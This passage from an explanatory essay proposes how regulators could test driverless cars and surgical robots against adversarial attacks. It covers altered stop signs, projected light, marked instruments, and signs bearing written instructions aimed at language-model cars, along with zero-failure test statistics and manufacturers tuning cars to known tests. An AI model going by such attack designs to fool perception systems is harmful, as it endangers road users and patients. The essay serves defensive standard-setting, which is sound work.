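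The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices came closer to covering this. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025), the draft listed model evasion, meaning inputs crafted to deceive a model, among the threats to such devices. That description doesn't depend on where the attacker changes the input, so it could cover a marked instrument as well as altered video. The draft was open for comment until April 2025, and the National Law Review expected changes and delays after the change of president. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, though a manufacturer that ignored them might find it harder to get a device cleared.

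### The EU's AI Act and its draft standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with the problem more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, and it lists model evasion as one such weakness. The law firm Lewis Silkin gives the example of a driverless car that reads a tampered stop sign as a speed limit sign. The firm also points out that the Act does little to explain what protection would be "appropriate".

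In the Act as passed in 2024, however, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the approval rules for cars. Article 15 does apply directly to AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, as is usual for surgical robots. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into regulated products.

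The phrase "unauthorised third parties" could also exclude hospital staff. They are the people most likely to tamper with an endoscope, but they have permission to handle it and may not count as third parties.

The European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, to help companies meet Article 15. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is listed for January 2027. Following the standard would be voluntary, but once the EU cites a standard of this kind in its Official Journal, the law presumes that products made to it meet the matching requirements.

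The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". This definition suits image files better than roads, where a poster over a whole sign makes a large change but can leave the sign readable. A company could test only faint noise and say it had covered adversarial examples. A strict assessor could instead use the draft's wider definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

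The CEN-CENELEC draft includes clauses on adversarial testing, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and the criteria for passing. It states that it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. Because it covers every kind of high-risk AI, it can hardly specify how far from a junction a car must recognise an altered sign, or how much force a robot may put on a needle. Standards for each kind of machine would have to set these requirements.

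### Choosing the attacker

A robustness standard would have to specify which attackers a system must withstand, because a car that resists a casual attacker may not resist an engineer who works on the attack for a year. For cars on public sale, a sensible minimum is an attacker who has bought the same model and spent several months testing altered signs on it. Nothing prevents a person from doing this, and it requires no stolen software. For a surgical robot, the standard could assume two attackers, one who controls the network and another who spends ten minutes alone with the endoscope.

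Testers can't spend several months on every car. The manufacturer could give them the model's parameters, so that they can calculate in days what an outsider would find slowly by trial and error. Manufacturers may object that this exposes trade secrets, but for cyber security, UNECE Regulation No. 155 already makes them show approval authorities enough confidential information to allow proper checks.

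The standard should also express the limits on an attacker's changes in units that an inspector can measure, such as the share of a sign's surface altered, the brightness of a lamp or the number of objects added, rather than in pixel values, which would be of little use at the roadside.

A robustness test should use altered signs that people can still read. When McAfee made a Tesla read 35 mph as 85, the camera's supplier replied that the sign could have confused a person too. A standard could prevent this argument by requiring testers to show each altered sign to a group of drivers, for about as long as they would see it from a moving car, and to use only the signs that nearly all of them read correctly.

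### Attacks to test and outcomes to count

The tests would have to include both hiding and appearing attacks, because a car that resists one may be more vulnerable to the other. A manufacturer could pass every hiding test by making the car stop on even weak evidence of a sign, but the car would then brake for posters. The standard therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of attack, and another for needless stops when there is no attack. Manufacturers will have to watch for such stops anyway, because Regulation No. 185 forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic.

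A first list of attacks on cars might include printed surfaces, solid objects, projected or pulsed light, false lane lines, false sensor signals and, for cars that use language models, signs with written instructions. It should also include crude changes made with tape or paint, since one small mark fooled the camera that McAfee tested. The list for surgical robots might include altered video, a dirty or scratched lens, a flickering lamp and marked instruments.

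Each attack tested needs a control that was not designed to cause errors, such as a random sticker of the same size or ordinary smoke. If the random sticker causes as many errors as the designed one, the system has a general weakness, and the manufacturer should fix that before addressing deliberate attacks.

Testers should count the hazardous outcomes that the whole machine produces. On a road, these would include running a stop sign, braking hard in moving traffic for something that isn't there, and leaving the lane. In surgery, they would include cutting outside an agreed area or pressing too hard on tissue. Counting misread frames would not be enough, as the stop-sign simulations showed. Each run would also have to be closed-loop.

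### Fifty-nine runs without a failure

Suppose a standard requires that an attack cause a hazardous outcome on fewer than 5% of approaches, with 95% confidence. By the zero-failure bound, n clean runs are enough if

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The car therefore has to complete 59 runs without a hazardous outcome.

The test is hard on good cars as well as bad ones. A car with a true rate of 1%, well within the limit, gets through 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time. Allowing a failure or two and adding runs keeps the same confidence and treats that car more fairly:

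| Hazardous outcomes allowed | Runs required | Chance that a car with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The manufacturer would have to choose a row before the test. Otherwise it could start with 59 runs and extend the test whenever a failure appeared, which would raise the chance of passing a car that should fail. Repeating the test also raises that chance. A car with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-run test on a single attempt, but a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A standard should make manufacturers report every attempt and explain what they changed after each failed attempt.

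The 59 runs must also differ from one another. In the car-park roof tests, each altered sign worked either every time or never, so 59 runs on one sunny afternoon might provide little more evidence than three. A better design chooses the speed, light, weather and sign position for each run at random from ranges that the standard sets. The result then describes the average over those ranges. A car that always fails at dusk could still pass if each run has only a 1-in-50 chance of taking place at dusk, so conditions that seem especially dangerous need 59 runs of their own.

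This is feasible, if tedious. Setting a separate limit for each of six altered signs takes 354 runs. The team on the car-park roof estimated at least ten hours for 30 runs with each of its six signs, so 59 with each would take about 20 hours per car. The changing light that was a nuisance for that team would be useful here. In their surgical study, Jin and colleagues ran 620 trials, enough for ten tests of 59. Testers could use simulators to find the conditions in which an attack works best, then do the counted runs on a track or bench.

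The 5% limit is an example, and a rather lenient one for a busy road. At the junction described earlier, an altered sign gave the attacker 100 chances a day, so a car that just met the limit could run the sign five times a day. Lowering the limit to 1% raises the number of clean runs required to 299. The limit should depend on the harm a failure would cause. It could be higher for a needless slowdown on an empty street than for a missed pedestrian, and should probably be among the lowest for a policy that holds a needle near an artery.

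### Testers who know the defence

Passing a test against old attacks proves little, because many published defences have later been broken. The testers would need a full description of the car's defences, then a fixed period, perhaps several weeks, to design new attacks on them. The 59 counted runs would begin only after that, using the best designs. The testers' report should state how many people worked on the attacks, for how long and with what access, because "no successful attack" is much weaker evidence after two days of work than after two months.

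A defence with a mathematical certificate could shorten this work, but testers would still have to try attacks outside the certificate's limit.

Software updates are also a problem, because a new perception model may be vulnerable to attacks that the old one resisted. Regulation No. 155 already requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle's technical performance on cybersecurity. A robustness standard could require a small set of repeat tests for each new perception model and a full test when the change is large. It would also need to set an expiry date for each result, even if the car stays the same, because attackers keep improving their methods.

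### What the machine does next

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes the fallback in the new UN rules. If a car needs a human to take over and none responds, it must bring itself to a safe, controlled state, called a mitigated risk condition. A robustness standard would have to test this fallback while an attack is still under way, because the attacker may still control part of the car's camera input.

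A fallback test needs to measure at least how often the fallback prevents harm and how often an attacker can trigger it when it isn't needed. In surgery, testers could use the interrupted stitches described earlier. They would need to report the longest handover times as well as the mean, because the slowest handovers are the ones that harm patients.

Regulators have not settled how much statistical evidence to require in such tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal for the UN guidance removed references to statistical methods and numbers of users from the explanation of what counts as sufficient testing of the fallback response. Another encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of people in their tests. The second would be more useful to an assessor, who could then see how high a failure rate the test might have missed.

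### Reporting attacks that caused no crash

Under Regulation No. 155, manufacturers must report on their monitoring at least once a year, including any new cyberattacks, and must equip vehicles to support later investigation of an attack. Regulation No. 185 also requires reports on dangerous events after sale. Whether either regulation covers an altered sign depends on definitions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, but stickers on a stop sign would not obviously count as such a threat.

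In the United States, manufacturers must report certain crashes. NHTSA asked in 2026 to renew this requirement but make it less demanding, which it says will focus reporting more on safety-critical information. Consumer Reports wants more detailed reports that include the miles driven and whether a remote worker was involved. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving cars. Even detailed crash reports would miss attacks that caused no crash.

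A standard could instead require a report when a car does something hazardous and the scene shows evidence of tampering, whether or not anyone was hurt. Manufacturers could find many possible cases automatically by looking for signs that are on a stored map but that several cars failed to detect. Most will be signs that have fallen or are hidden by overgrown hedges, which would be useful information for the road authority. For the rest, the manufacturer should keep the original images, since a log that records only "no sign detected" wouldn't show whether there was a sticker on the sign.

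Other manufacturers need a prompt, confidential warning because the same design may work on their cars, and publication should wait until they have had time to respond. Hospitals could follow the same procedure, keeping the raw video and setting aside the instrument and lens uncleaned after an unexplained movement.

### Tuning to the test, and attacks missing from the list

Critics of fixed tests say that manufacturers will train for them. If engineers know which six altered signs an assessor uses, they can add those signs to the training data, and the car will pass without being harder to fool in any other way. Volkswagen went further with emissions tests. American regulators revealed in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise a test and pollute less while it lasted.

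Secrecy and variety make it much harder to tune a car to the test. The standard can publish the kinds of attack and their limits, while the testers keep the designs secret, replace them regularly and buy the cars from ordinary dealers. The testers can also check for tuning by comparing results on published and secret designs. Suppose a car has no hazardous outcomes in 59 runs with published designs and six in 59 with secret ones. If the two sets were equally hard and the car had no special training, all six hazardous outcomes would fall in the secret set less than 2% of the time. Training on published attacks isn't always cheating, because adversarial training works that way. A car that also resists the secret designs has become more robust.

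A harder problem is that no list of attacks can be complete, and a list written into a regulation like the global one on automated driving would be out of date before it took effect. That regulation took roughly ten years to finalise, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Athalye needed about a week to answer the claim that a change of angle defeats adversarial images.

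Defenders of testing are partly right to compare it to crash tests, which cover only a few kinds of collision but make cars safer in others too. But an attacker can study the test and choose an attack it doesn't cover. It would therefore be better to keep the list of attacks outside the regulation, in a document that a technical body revises every few months, and to reserve part of each test for attacks that aren't on the list. The certificate should also state exactly what the testers tried, because nobody can support a claim like "secure against adversarial attack." A regulator can use a narrower claim, such as "fewer than 5% hazardous outcomes from printed changes to stop signs, in daylight, up to 50 km/h."

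Manufacturers may also object to the cost, given that nobody has recorded an injury from such an attack. Work zones and school buses already cause failures, and work on altered signs would take engineers' time away from fixing them. This is a good reason to start with a modest standard, perhaps 59 runs for a few of the easiest attacks. But much of the work would also reduce the harm from ordinary problems such as fallen signs and surgical smoke.
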